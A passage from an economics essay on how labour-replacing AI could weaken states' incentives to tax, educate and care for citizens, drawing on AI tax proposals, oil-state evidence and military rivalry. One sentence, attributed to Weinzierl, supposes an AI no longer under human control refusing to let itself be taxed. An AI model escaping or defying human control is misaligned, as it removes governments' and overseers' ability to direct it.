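If they reinvest nearly all of it in more AI, the economy has reached Stage 2, and the state has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital could grow by 20% a year untaxed, it would still grow by about 15% with this tax, and the revenue would double roughly every five years.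 With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait for consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

During Stage 1, the framework advises against taxing the servers and robots that firms use in production, except as a fallback, because this would slow investment. AI companies would like this advice, and Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the reasoning is standard tax theory and Anthropic had no input into the paper. Growiec and colleagues focus on workers' incentives rather than revenue, and the best policy in their model is instead to subsidise AI at first and start taxing it once office workers would rather do manual jobs.

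Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers the transition less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have VAT, and they already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and profits, whatever the theory recommends. He explains that taxing owners makes the economic system legitimate to everyone else, and the case for doing so would be stronger still if AI had made a few owners vastly richer. But he doubts that taxes, including the 4% rate, would mean much in a version of Stage 2 where humans no longer controlled the AI, since it is unclear why the AI would let anyone tax it.

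### Why AI income is harder to tax than a salary

A salary is easy to tax because the employer reports it and the worker usually lives in the country. Profits are harder to tax, and states tax them more lightly. Across the OECD, taxes and social contributions take an average of 34.9% of what it costs to employ someone, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2%, according to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The corporate rate also applies only to what a company has left after deducting its costs.

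A hypothetical firm spends $100,000 a year on an accountant, and the state gets $34,900 of that. The firm replaces the accountant with an AI service that costs $40,000 and keeps the other $60,000 as profit, on which it pays about $12,100 in tax. The state loses nearly two-thirds of its revenue from that job unless it can also tax the AI supplier.

Carvalho expects the supplier's share to grow. Once a firm has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, the leading suppliers could raise their prices and capture most of the gain. If the service's price rose to $90,000, the firm's extra profit would shrink to $10,000 and its tax to about $2,000. The rest of the gain would appear in the supplier's accounts, possibly in another country. Competition between suppliers would prevent this, but then the firm's own competitors would probably force it to pass the savings on to customers. The state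 would collect only the consumption tax those customers paid when they spent the savings on something else.

A supplier with customers everywhere has a lot of choice about where to report its profits. It can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, which leaves them with little profit. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to the Windfall Trust. The trust puts the worldwide cost of profit shifting at between $100 billion and $240 billion a year.

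*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI, as Britain might from the United States. The foreign owner collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output. Corporate tax mostly misses this fee, because local firms deduct it as a cost. A robot tax reaches only the robots, and a tax on computing misses the value of the intellectual property. In the simulation, a levy on AI revenue earned in the country works, as does a tax on the fee as it crosses the border. Without either tax, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital. If the fee rises as automation spreads, they end up owning nearly all of it.

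The simulation takes the foreign-owned fee as given and does not estimate how likely such a fee is. Its results show that the same tax can work in one country and fail in another. The United States could tax the owners through progressive income and wealth taxes because they live there, but Britain could not, because its residents wouldn't hold the wealth.

Some AI income might never show up as a sale. Carvalho thinks AI companies could buy energy suppliers, chip makers and the businesses that use their models, and a company that supplies itself can choose its internal prices. Similarly, a family that owned a capable robot would pay tax when buying it, but not on the cooking, cleaning and childcare it did afterwards.

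### Competition between tax authorities

Countries could stop some of this by acting together, and more than 140 of them have agreed on a plan. The first part would take a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of sales and divide the right to tax it among countries according to where the customers are. Suppose an AI company had sales of $100 billion and profits of $40 billion. A country with a tenth of its customers could tax $750 million of those profits, which at a 20% rate would raise $150 million on $10 billion of sales. Even this modest measure has stalled, mainly because of American objections. The second part, a minimum corporate tax of 15%, is going ahead but does not apply to American multinationals.

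The Windfall Trust proposes raising both the minimum rate and the share of profits that countries can tax where the customers are. It estimates very roughly that a 25% minimum would bring in at least $400 billion a year, and concedes that there is little chance of this soon.

Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, inequality will become extreme without a global and highly progressive tax on capital. A country that taxed capital heavily on its own could lose new investment to its neighbours. Drago and Laine think a state that funded a basic income by taxing AI firms could fall behind in the same way. But a tax on monopoly profits alone would leave firms with enough reason to invest, so a state could raise some money without falling behind.

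### Bargaining with the firms that pay

Wage taxes come from millions of people, none of whom can threaten the budget alone, but AI taxes might come from a handful of companies. If five firms paid equal shares of all the capital tax in the earlier example, after the rise to 22.5%, each would supply 15% of the state's revenue.

Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall sharply just as more people need welfare payments. To keep paying for their basic functions, governments would have to negotiate higher taxes on companies and capital with the AI sector. In return, the sector would gain a good deal of power over what governments fund. It might favour power lines and security over universities, though a firm that still needed engineers or public goodwill might want universities funded too.

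AI firms could also threaten to withdraw their services. In a country whose offices and hospitals ran on foreign AI, a withdrawal would be like a general strike called by the firms instead of the workers. The threat would be much weaker if AI became cheap enough for every country to run its own.

Governments also have some bargaining power. Carvalho himself expects the leading firms to rely on the American state for physical security, favourable regulation and cheap capital, and a government that provides these can ask for a lot in return. A small country that only buys AI has less to offer, mainly access to its customers and perhaps some minerals or electricity.

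### Taxing what can't move

AI also depends on things that are hard to hide. A data centre is a large building that uses a great deal of electricity, and its owner can't move it to a tax haven. Drago and Laine expect land, energy and data centres to keep their value after AI has replaced most workers. A state could tax all of these without knowing where the AI company reports its profits.

This reply works best for land. A tax on a site doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the state can set it high without losing anything. Korinek and Lockwood say the same of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. They are more cautious about mineral deposits, since companies may look for fewer new ones if they expect to lose the proceeds. Data centres, however, have to be built. A state can tax an existing one heavily, but the owner may then put the next one elsewhere, and the chips need replacing every few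 years. Trammell notes that American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states.

How much a state can collect from the AI business depends on which part of it is scarce. If many companies offer equally good models, competition will hold down their profits, and more of the income will go to whoever owns the best sites and the cheapest power. Taxes on fixed assets would then raise a lot. If one or two companies have much better models, most of the income will go to their intellectual property, which is the easiest part to move abroad. A country with no data centres has nothing of this kind to tax, even if its whole economy runs on AI.

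For countries that do have them, these taxes could solve much of the revenue problem. But a state that relied on payments from a few guarded sites, run by a few companies with hardly any staff, would get its money much as an oil state does.

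## What oil and mineral states spend on their people

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Such states are the closest thing to a historical test of the intelligence curse, because their governments have had money for decades without needing most citizens to earn it. Rentier state theory grew out of the oil countries of the Middle East, and Mahdavy set it out in 1970, according to *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East* (Cockx and Francken, 2015).

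The theory is that a government with enough oil money can leave its people almost untaxed, and that people who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money. Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, adds that people mind a loss more than a gain they never received. Taxpayers can see what they lose, but hardly anyone knows what their share of the oil money would have been.

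*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes two opposite views of how oil wealth affects ordinary people. Rentier-state theorists expect rulers to buy loyalty with generous welfare. Economists who build formal models of these regimes expect rulers to neglect their people, because an oil ruler gains little from the taxes that healthier and better-educated people would pay, and educated people are more likely to cause political trouble.

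Neither camp thinks an oil state educates people for the fiscal return. A sultan may build a school for the same reason he would pay a pension, to keep parents loyal, though the children still learn to read. So high spending on schools in an oil state doesn't prove that the state needs skilled people.

### Whether resource money reaches the schools

*Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development* (Gylfason, 2000) compared about 90 countries by natural capital's share of their national wealth, counting assets such as oil, minerals and farmland. Where that share was 18 percentage points higher, public spending on education was lower by about 1% of national income. Secondary school enrolment was about ten points lower for every additional five points of natural capital's share. In 1997 the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, sent 57% of their young people to secondary school,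 against 64% worldwide. They spent less than 4% of national income on education, against a world average of almost 5%.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of natural resources. National wealth here includes human capital, so educating people lowers natural capital's share of the total. Gylfason acknowledges this bias but doubts that it is serious, because other measures of resource wealth show the same link with slow growth. Poverty also confounds the comparison, since poor countries tend to have both a high share of natural capital and few children in secondary school. Once Gylfason allows for how rich each country was in 1965, the associated fall in enrolment roughly halves. Natural capital also accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in education spending.

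Later work covered more countries and followed them over time. *Natural resources* (Cockx and Francken, 2016) studied 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that those more dependent on resources spent less of their GDP on public education. The effect came mainly from "point-source" resources, such as oil and minerals, which companies extract from a few sites. An earlier paper, *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (Cockx and Francken, 2014), found that resource-dependent countries also had lower public health spending.

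In Cockx and Francken's study of the Middle East and North Africa, education spending fell by about 0.29% of GDP when natural capital's share of a country's wealth rose by ten percentage points, or by 0.36% if the rise was in oil wealth. But this estimate rests on 39 observations from 17 countries. The result for natural resources as a whole also disappears when they adjust for changes that affected all the countries at once, although their tests suggest the adjustment is unnecessary.

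A more basic problem with measuring spending against GDP is that the share can fall even when spending rises. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and spends 5 on schools. It strikes oil, its income rises to 150, and it raises school spending to 6.5. Its schools now have 30% more money, but their share of national income has fallen from 5% to 4.3%. In a study of spending shares, this fall would count as a resource curse.

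Stijns (2001), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, studied 102 countries between 1970 and 1999 and found, contrary to Gylfason, that countries with more mineral wealth had more human capital. An extra dollar of resource income brought five cents of extra education spending a year. At that rate, the country in the example would spend another 2.5 on schools and their share would stay at 5%, so resource income would fund about as much schooling per dollar as other income.

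Comparing countries with similar incomes can also make resource wealth look worse for children than it is. Children in Africa's resource-rich countries are more likely to die in infancy and less likely to attend school than children in other countries with similar incomes, according to ECDPM's *From mines and wells to well-built minds*. But oil is often the reason the incomes are similar, so the fairer comparison is with the same country without its oil, which would usually be poorer. Eibl and Hertog mention a few studies that come closer to this by controlling only for conditions that existed before the oil, and these find that resources improve health and education.

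Oil booms in the American South in the first half of the twentieth century also benefited public education, according to LSE Business Review (2018). The oil counties were in a country that already had elections, courts and a large economy outside oil.

These studies suggest that resource money tends to lower the priority states give to schooling, but not necessarily the amount they spend on it. If labour-replacing AI tripled national income, a state could cut education from 4.9% of GDP to 2% and still spend more on each child than it does now. Children might then be well taught even though their government no longer had much interest in how they turned out.

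### Growth and democracy

Natural resources could harm schools indirectly if they slow growth or keep autocrats in power. In Gylfason's data, a ten-percentage-point higher share of natural capital in national wealth goes with annual growth about one percentage point lower, and education accounts for almost half of that difference. Venables (2016) writes in *Using Natural Resources for Development* that few developing countries have turned their underground resources into skills, infrastructure and lasting growth.

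Whether the resources are the cause is less clear. A country that has failed to develop other industries will look dependent on its mines even if the mines did not cause the failure. Viguié (2025), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, tested this for minerals needed for the energy transition, using data from 1970 to 2019. Production had no robust effect on growth, and the apparent harm from dependence came largely from this kind of reverse causation.

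The claim that oil props up autocracies has met a similar objection. Most earlier studies compared different countries over fairly short periods, so a lasting feature of a country, such as its colonial history, could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) followed individual countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012) note in a reply, *The Big Oil Change*, that these data go back to 1800.

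Such a long record includes decades when many oil states didn't control their oil. Many took control only in the 1970s, and before that foreign companies kept much of the profit. A government that received little oil money in 1930 provides little evidence about how governments that live on oil money behave. The evidence that oil creates autocracies is weaker than the popular version of the resource curse implies, but oil could still make an existing autocracy less interested in its people.

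### Schools compared with cash

Endrikat's study is the most useful for distinguishing investment in citizens from support for them. It covers 139 countries from 1992 to 2010 and measures each kind of spending as a share of the government's budget, which avoids the problem with GDP. It also examines whether resource income has a different effect in autocracies.

The link between resource wealth and education spending seems to depend on how autocratic a country is. At an average level of autocracy, a resource share of GDP that is ten percentage points higher goes with an education share of the budget that is about 1.6 percentage points lower. In countries two points more autocratic than average, on a scale from 0 to 6, the drop is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average education share of only 13%. In countries two points more democratic than average, there is no drop.

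Social protection, which includes pensions, shows no such loss. In the simplest comparison, autocracies with more resource income spent more on it, but this pattern faded after Endrikat controlled for income, age and other differences. Resource-rich autocracies didn't spend a larger share on their armies, though Endrikat had expected them to. When Endrikat followed the same countries over time, the effect on education was in the same direction but mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

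This is roughly what one would predict if rulers wanted people content but had no use for their skills. Cash may also serve a ruler who fears unrest better than schools would. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that distributing a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, most effectively through direct payments to people, but that distributing a small share can trigger it. A ruler who pays out AI income to keep the peace might therefore do better to pay a lot or nothing, and neither option requires spending on education.

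### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and both then spent decades under one autocrat, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Infant mortality normally covers the first year of life and child mortality the first five, so using the same measure for both countries would make the gap in 2010 at least as wide.

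The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because Oman was exporting oil by the late 1960s, about 25 years before Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the mid-1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been receiving oil money for about 15 years. Obiang's small circle kept most of it, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

Oman's own history is better evidence, because the country had oil for several years before its government spent much on its people. Sultan Said, the father of Qaboos, was obsessed with staying out of debt and stalled the few schools and clinics he had begun. He also feared the political effects of education, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

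Meanwhile, a leftist insurgency began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 it was openly Marxist and aimed to take over the whole country. The rebels' main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. In 1969 a second movement began organising young people in the rest of the country. Its attack on the army in 1970 set off a palace coup that July, in which Qaboos deposed his father with British backing.

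Qaboos and the British both thought development would prevent a revolution, and the new government ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days of taking power. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. It had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Total government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose another 70% in 1972. Oil income was growing fast enough to pay for both schools and soldiers, and defence still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976.

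Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil spend generously on welfare when they face a threat of revolt. A ruler could rely on force alone, but soldiers may defect and the fighting may spread. Welfare can reduce support for the rebels, and oil revenue can pay for it without taxes on the elite or cuts to the army. Welfare works much less well against separatists, because better schools won't persuade them to give up on independence.

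To see whether this held outside Oman, they looked for countries where a mass movement had seriously threatened to replace the regime. For each one, they built a statistical comparison from countries without such a threat, chosen to match its earlier path, then tracked both for 15 years. In oil-rich countries under threat, secondary enrolment rose by 15 points relative to the comparison, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. These threats had no consistent benefit in countries without oil, and separatist threats had none anywhere.

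The pattern held for leftist movements, which demand redistribution, but not for the few religious or fascist ones in the data. It also didn't appear for mineral income or foreign aid, perhaps because the sums were much smaller than for oil. Threatened regimes increased repression along with welfare. The study can't show that oil states without a threat treat their people worse than states without oil, which is the claim the intelligence curse argument most depends on.

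Drago and Laine know this work but object that the ruler's underlying incentive to neglect people remains, that a regime could take back what it gave, and that AI could end the threat of revolt. Oman is some evidence against the second objection. Its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services. Cutting those services would have given a new opposition something to rally around. A regime that could stop any opposition from forming wouldn't have that worry, so the case against Oman as a model depends mostly on how AI affects the chances of revolt.

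### Norway, and what it can prove

Norway is the usual example of an oil country that treated its people well. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press long before it found oil. The state takes about 80% of the oil profits through taxes and fees and invests the proceeds abroad, according to Gylfason. The share of young Norwegians entering higher education rose from 26% in 1980 to 62% in 1997.

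Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth but where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They credit Norway's success to its institutions, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that. Congo went through colonial rule, long autocracy and two wars, while Norway was already fairly rich and well educated when it found oil. Mines are also much easier for rebels to seize than North Sea oil platforms.

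Botswana is better evidence for the role of institutions, because it was poor and had very little schooling at independence. Gylfason found that only four of 65 resource-rich countries combined high investment with growth above 4% a year between 1970 and 1998. Botswana was the only one of the four to do so without industrialising. Its economy depended on diamonds, and it had one of the highest rates of education spending in the world.

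Statistical studies also support the role of institutions, though they have their own weaknesses. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Endrikat tried to rule out the possibility that education itself creates better government. The study used colonial-era death rates among European settlers, on the theory that Europeans built worse institutions where they couldn't safely live. Resource-rich autocracies still spent less on education, but this test covers only about 40 former colonies.

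Even if institutions explain Norway's success, Norway is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because its government still needs its people. It relies on personal income tax and social contributions almost as much as the average OECD country does, and Norwegians kept working, including in the ministries and the army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while it still depends on its people's work and taxes, but there is no example among oil states of a democracy that stopped needing them.

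### The Gulf states now

Cockx and Francken describe public education spending in the Middle East and North Africa as high but weighted towards universities. Results have not kept up with spending. In UN rankings from 2014, Qatar came first in income per person but 31st in the Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and life expectancy. Kuwait came 3rd and 46th, and Oman 18th and 56th. Part of this gap exists because oil raises income so much. But a state that educates people mainly to please them also has less reason to check whether they learn useful skills.

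Several Gulf governments are trying to make their economies less dependent on oil. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme promises support for businesses of every size, and oil producers across the region have introduced new taxes and cut subsidies that had lasted for generations. If these governments succeed, they will rely more on people's work and taxes, and skilled citizens will be worth more to them. This fits Drago and Laine's account of incentives, and it also shows that the incentive to invest in people can return, as long as they could do something valuable if the state trained them.

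### How far AI resembles oil

An oil state that neglects its schools usually makes itself poorer, because educated citizens could have built other industries. The neglect is therefore partly a mistake, which a wiser government or a fall in the oil price can correct. If AI did nearly all work better than people, neglecting their skills would do the economy very little harm. Under the intelligence curse, the government doesn't need people's taxes and nobody needs their labour. Oil states let us study only the first of these conditions.

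A government that expects its wells to run dry, or its customers to switch to other energy, also has a reason to train its people for whatever comes next. A state that lived on income from AI would have no such deadline. It would have to keep investors willing to replace ageing chips, but that is a reason to look after investors rather than citizens.

Oil and mineral revenue rises and falls with prices. Over five decades, the economies of resource-rich states in the Middle East and North Africa were about twice as volatile as those of their resource-poor neighbours, according to work that Cockx and Francken cite. Governments hired and built in good years and cut back in bad ones. Some of the damage to schools in oil states may come from this instability rather than from rulers' incentives. AI income could be steadier once the technology had matured, because it would come from almost every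 industry. Before then, a price war between AI companies or a collapse in investment could still reduce the income of a government that relied on them.

Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so their own citizens can be poor without hurting sales. An AI company in a large country would have many of its customers at home, at least at first. But most countries would buy AI rather than sell it. They would resemble oil importers such as Japan and South Korea, which had few resources and grew rich by educating people and exporting what they made. If AI replaced human labour, countries could no longer grow rich this way. A government in this position might want to look after its citizens as much as ever but lack the money, which is a different problem from a rich government losing interest in them.

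The oil and AI industries both need some skilled workers, but in oil this need does little for everyone else. Drilling is capital-intensive and technically advanced, and it has few links to the surrounding economy. A government can train a few thousand engineers, or hire them from abroad as the Gulf states often do, without investing in the rest of the population. AI currently needs researchers, chip engineers and electricians. Unless it needed very large numbers of them, a state could meet the demand with a handful of good universities.

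Ownership could make AI more or less like oil. In Cockx and Francken's worldwide study, the harm to education spending came mainly from resources produced at a few sites. Frontier AI resembles these resources only as long as a few companies control it. Most oil states own the oil in the ground and receive the money directly, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government has to tax them or bargain with them for a share. The rentier might therefore be a company, and the state might depend on it.

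Many of the countries where AI is most advanced or most widely used, and which have the most to lose, are long-standing democracies with large tax systems and universal schooling. The cases of Norway, Botswana and the American South suggest that a windfall does less harm in such places. China is the major exception, and Endrikat's results suggest that the schools that lose out are those in autocracies with large resource incomes. But Norway's oil added to an economy that still ran on people's work, whereas AI would also take over the jobs that have given citizens of these democracies much of their influence.

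## Military rivalry as a reason to educate

Some governments have opened schools because they feared a foreign army, unlike Oman's new government, which opened them in 1970 because it feared a revolution at home. States that fear a foreign army enough might keep educating people even when schooling no longer brings in any tax revenue, because a country with uneducated soldiers risks losing its next war.

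### France after Sedan, and Meiji Japan

In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) describe two countries that built mass school systems after a military shock. One was France, where schools in the 1860s were mostly private and largely religious, and a fifth of the population spoke only local dialects. Victor Duruy, the education minister, wanted sweeping reforms, but Napoleon III let the legislature defeat them. In September 1870 the Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan, and a few months later Germany took Alsace and Lorraine. Much of the French elite blamed the schools, and journalists credited Prussian schoolteachers with the victory at Sedan.

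School enrolment and spending in France picked up in the 1870s. In the 1880s, education minister Jules Ferry made public elementary schools free, made attendance compulsory from age six to thirteen, and required a school in every village with more than 20 school-age children. France built 17,320 schools. Primary enrolment rose from 1,176 per 10,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 1,430 in 1912, and literacy rose from 80% to 96%. Teachers told children from their first day that their first duty was to defend the fatherland.

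The defeat also brought down Napoleon III's empire and led to a more democratic republic, so it is hard to say how much of this came from fear of Germany. Japan is a clearer case, because its government stayed autocratic. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy gave Japan the choice of opening to trade or facing war. The leaders who took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 studied the West and concluded that its strength came from mass schooling and mass conscription. In 1872 they made four years of school compulsory.

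Many Japanese hated this. Angry taxpayers destroyed at least 2,000 schools, close to a tenth of the total, and for the first decade no more than half of school-age children attended. But primary enrolment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910, and Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The Meiji leaders knew that literate subjects might be harder to rule, as Sultan Said feared in Oman, but they decided that leaving people uneducated was more dangerous.

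The army can't have been Japan's only reason to educate its people. Literacy among Japanese women rose from 8% in 1865 to 68% in 1910, although nobody planned for them to fight. The government also wanted a modern economy.

### Rivalries since 1830

To see whether this happened more widely, Aghion and colleagues collected primary enrolment figures for 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. The long records are European, and most other countries' figures start only after the Second World War. They measured military threats with a list of rivalries by the political scientist William Thompson, who counted two states as rivals if their leaders saw each other as competitors, enemies and threats that might turn military. Aghion and colleagues report that the list has 174 rivalries, such as Britain and Japan from 1932 to 1945. They compared each country with itself over time, after allowing for worldwide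 trends, and left out years when it was at war.

They have three main findings:

- A country with a rival had about 55 more primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, or 5% more than the average of 1,054. A war in the previous ten years went with about 102 more.
- Democracies had fewer pupils than autocracies facing the same threat. Each point on a scale from −10 to 10 went with about seven fewer per 10,000.
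- Enrolment rose more in response to rivalry in democracies. In a country in the middle of the scale, a rivalry went with 94 more pupils per 10,000, and each extra point of democracy added 22.

By the same arithmetic, the third finding implies that rivalry adds nothing to schooling in a country that scores about −4, and goes with less schooling in more autocratic ones. Meiji Japan doesn't fit this pattern well. But if the pattern is right, rivalry gives the least protection to people in the most autocratic states, where Endrikat also found that resource wealth did the most harm to education's share of the budget.

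The link between rivalry and schooling might not be causal. A nationalist government could build schools to make children loyal and also pick fights with its neighbours. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at rivalries that a country had no part in. Suppose Chad borders a country that has a rivalry with a distant state, and Chad has no quarrel with either. Chad didn't choose that rivalry, but its region is now more dangerous. Rivalries of this kind were associated with about 110 more pupils per 10,000.

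They also used these neighbouring rivalries to estimate the effect of a country's own rivalries, and got 837 extra pupils per 10,000. This is 15 times the simple estimate and nearly 80% of average enrolment, which is too large to believe. It is so large because a neighbour's rivalry raises a country's own chance of having a rival by only 13 percentage points, and the method attributes the whole rise in enrolment to that small change. The estimate will also be wrong if neighbouring rivalries affect schools in other ways. It could be too high if they spread nationalism, or too low if they reduce trade and leave a country poorer. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are possible.

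Most of the results also lose statistical significance under a stricter test that allows for how slowly enrolment and institutions change within a country. The published version, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), describes all three findings as associations. The findings make it fairly likely that threats lead states to educate more people, but the estimated size of the effect is unreliable.

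There is also some evidence that schooling helped countries win wars. Among countries that went to war within ten years, those with higher primary enrolment were more likely to win, after adjusting for the size of both armies. Military spending per person made no clear difference. The comparison didn't adjust for industrialisation, which could have helped countries both enrol more children and win wars.

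### Why rulers would pay for other people's schooling

Aghion and colleagues explain their findings with a model of two equally large groups, the rulers and everyone else. The rulers first decide how much schooling, *e*, to provide. War may then break out, with probability *p*, and a defeat destroys everybody's income. Schooling makes people more productive and also makes it easier for them to fight well. The rulers choose *e* to maximise

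$$\big[(1-p)+p\,\pi(e,\theta)\big]\times\big[(1-\theta)\,y(e)-c(e)\big]$$

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding defeat, where *π* is the chance of winning a war if one comes. The second is what the rulers keep, which is output *y* minus the cost of schools *c* and the share of output *θ* that the country's institutions force them to leave to everyone else. A higher *θ* represents more democracy.

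Suppose the rulers have an income of 100 and face a 20% chance of war. If schooling raises their chance of winning from 50% to 60%, their chance of avoiding defeat rises from 90% to 92%, and they would pay a little over 2 for that increase. If war were twice as likely, they would pay nearly 5.

Democracy has two opposite effects on schooling in this model. Rulers who have to share the country's output gain less from making people productive, so they spend less on schools in peacetime. But people fight harder for a country in which they have something to lose, so sharing makes schooling a better investment when the threat of war is high. The lower peacetime spending could also have other causes. Elected leaders may expect to leave office before a new school produces benefits, and one study that Aghion and colleagues cite found that poor voters in Brazil preferred cash transfers to spending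 on primary schools.

The wartime result depends on the assumption that the efforts of the elite and ordinary people are complements, as when elite officers are little use without willing soldiers. Aghion and colleagues say their conclusions would change dramatically if ordinary people's war effort were not indispensable. They also checked the model against road-building, which should depend less on anyone's willingness to fight. Rivalry sped up road paving about equally in democracies and autocracies, as the model predicts.

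Autonomous weapons would change the first bracket. If schooling raised the chance of winning by only one percentage point, the rulers in the example would pay about 0.2 for it. If schooling made no difference to the chance of winning, the danger of war would not affect their decision about schools, however great that danger was. If AI also did the economy's work, schooling would no longer raise output either, and the rulers would do best to spend nothing on it.

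States have had enemies for thousands of years, but for most of that time their rulers left peasants illiterate. In Aghion and colleagues' data, military rivalry is associated with higher school enrolment only once industry makes up about 20% of the economy or about 10% of people live in cities. These thresholds are for a country in the middle of the democracy scale. They take this pattern as a sign that modern weapons and complex strategies made educated soldiers more valuable, since armies had presumably always wanted discipline and patriotism.

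Patriotism may have become more important too, because states had stopped relying on mercenaries. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites began to provide public goods, take less for themselves and promote a common national identity so that people would accept fighting in mass armies. Whether states wanted skilled soldiers or loyal ones, they built schools for everyone because they needed so many soldiers.

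### The rise and decline of the mass army

That need lasted about a century. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years when they were at war:

| | 17th century | 18th century | 19th century | 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers (thousands) | 95 | 180 | 482 | 2,763 |
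| Share of population | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The two world wars account for much of the jump in the last column. Onorato and colleagues think railways made such large armies possible. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but somebody had to carry their food and ammunition, and an army that lived off the land had to keep moving or starve. France first made serious military use of railways in 1859. After that, great powers at war had about 2 million more soldiers on average than before, and each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

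To fill these armies, states had to call up men of every class. Japan made conscription universal in 1873, a year after it made school compulsory, and Russia followed in 1874. Higher literacy was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways. Perhaps nationalism, for which this study uses literacy as a proxy, could fill an army only once trains could supply it. Another possibility, which Onorato and colleagues also suggest, is that states with mass armies invested more in schools.

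Later technology had the opposite effect. Cruise missiles and other precision weapons let a state hit distant targets without sending an army. By the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their main war plan, which was to push a mass army west across Europe. After 1970 great-power armies in wartime were about 1.2 million soldiers smaller, and the share of the population in uniform fell back to roughly its level before the railways. But great powers fought few wars in those years and were also acquiring nuclear weapons, so the study can't isolate the effect of precision weapons.

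Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Many other democracies did the same over the following decades, especially after the Cold War (Poutvaara and Wagener 2007, *Conscription*).

### What happened to spending afterwards

If states paid for schools and welfare mainly to get soldiers, they would probably spend less once they needed fewer of them. War has increased social spending, and Obinger (2020), in *Conscription, the Military, and Welfare State Development*, gives three possible reasons: armies wanted a large and healthy population, governments needed loyalty, and conscripts expected something in return for their "blood tax". In Japan, the military lobbied for a ministry of health and welfare and got one in 1938, according to ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century*. Germany's Weimar Republic spent as much as 20% of its budget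 on veterans.

The same article reports results from Obinger and Schmitt, who scored countries by how hard the Second World War had hit them. Each extra point on their index, roughly the difference between Norway and Italy, was associated with additional social spending of about 1.1% of GDP, at a time when the average was 8.5%. The effect had disappeared about 25 years after the war, but social spending kept growing for other reasons. In the 17 countries with long records, it more than doubled as a share of GDP between 1960 and 2000 while armies were shrinking, so support for citizens evidently didn't depend on a mass army.

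The evidence on education is less direct. Rich countries still spend an average of 4.9% of GDP on it, although volunteer forces have replaced mass armies almost everywhere. The draft may even have kept some people out of university. *Does Military Draft Discourage Enrollment in Higher Education?* used OECD data from 1960 to 2000 and found lower enrolment in countries with conscription, though usually at low statistical significance. The study measured young people's choices rather than governments' willingness to fund education, but it gives no sign that education suffered when the draft ended.

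States therefore had reasons besides military need to keep schools open. This is only modestly reassuring, because employers' demand for educated workers was growing during the same decades that the state lost its military reason to educate people. Labour-replacing AI could remove both reasons at once, and we can't infer from the end of conscription what a state would do then.

In the United States, veterans and their families receive increasingly generous benefits, which has widened the gap between them and civilians, according to ScienceNordic. The same is true of Israel, which still has conscription. This pattern suggests that a state that depended on a small number of soldiers and engineers might look after them very well without doing much for anyone else.

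### Whether democracy depended on the infantry

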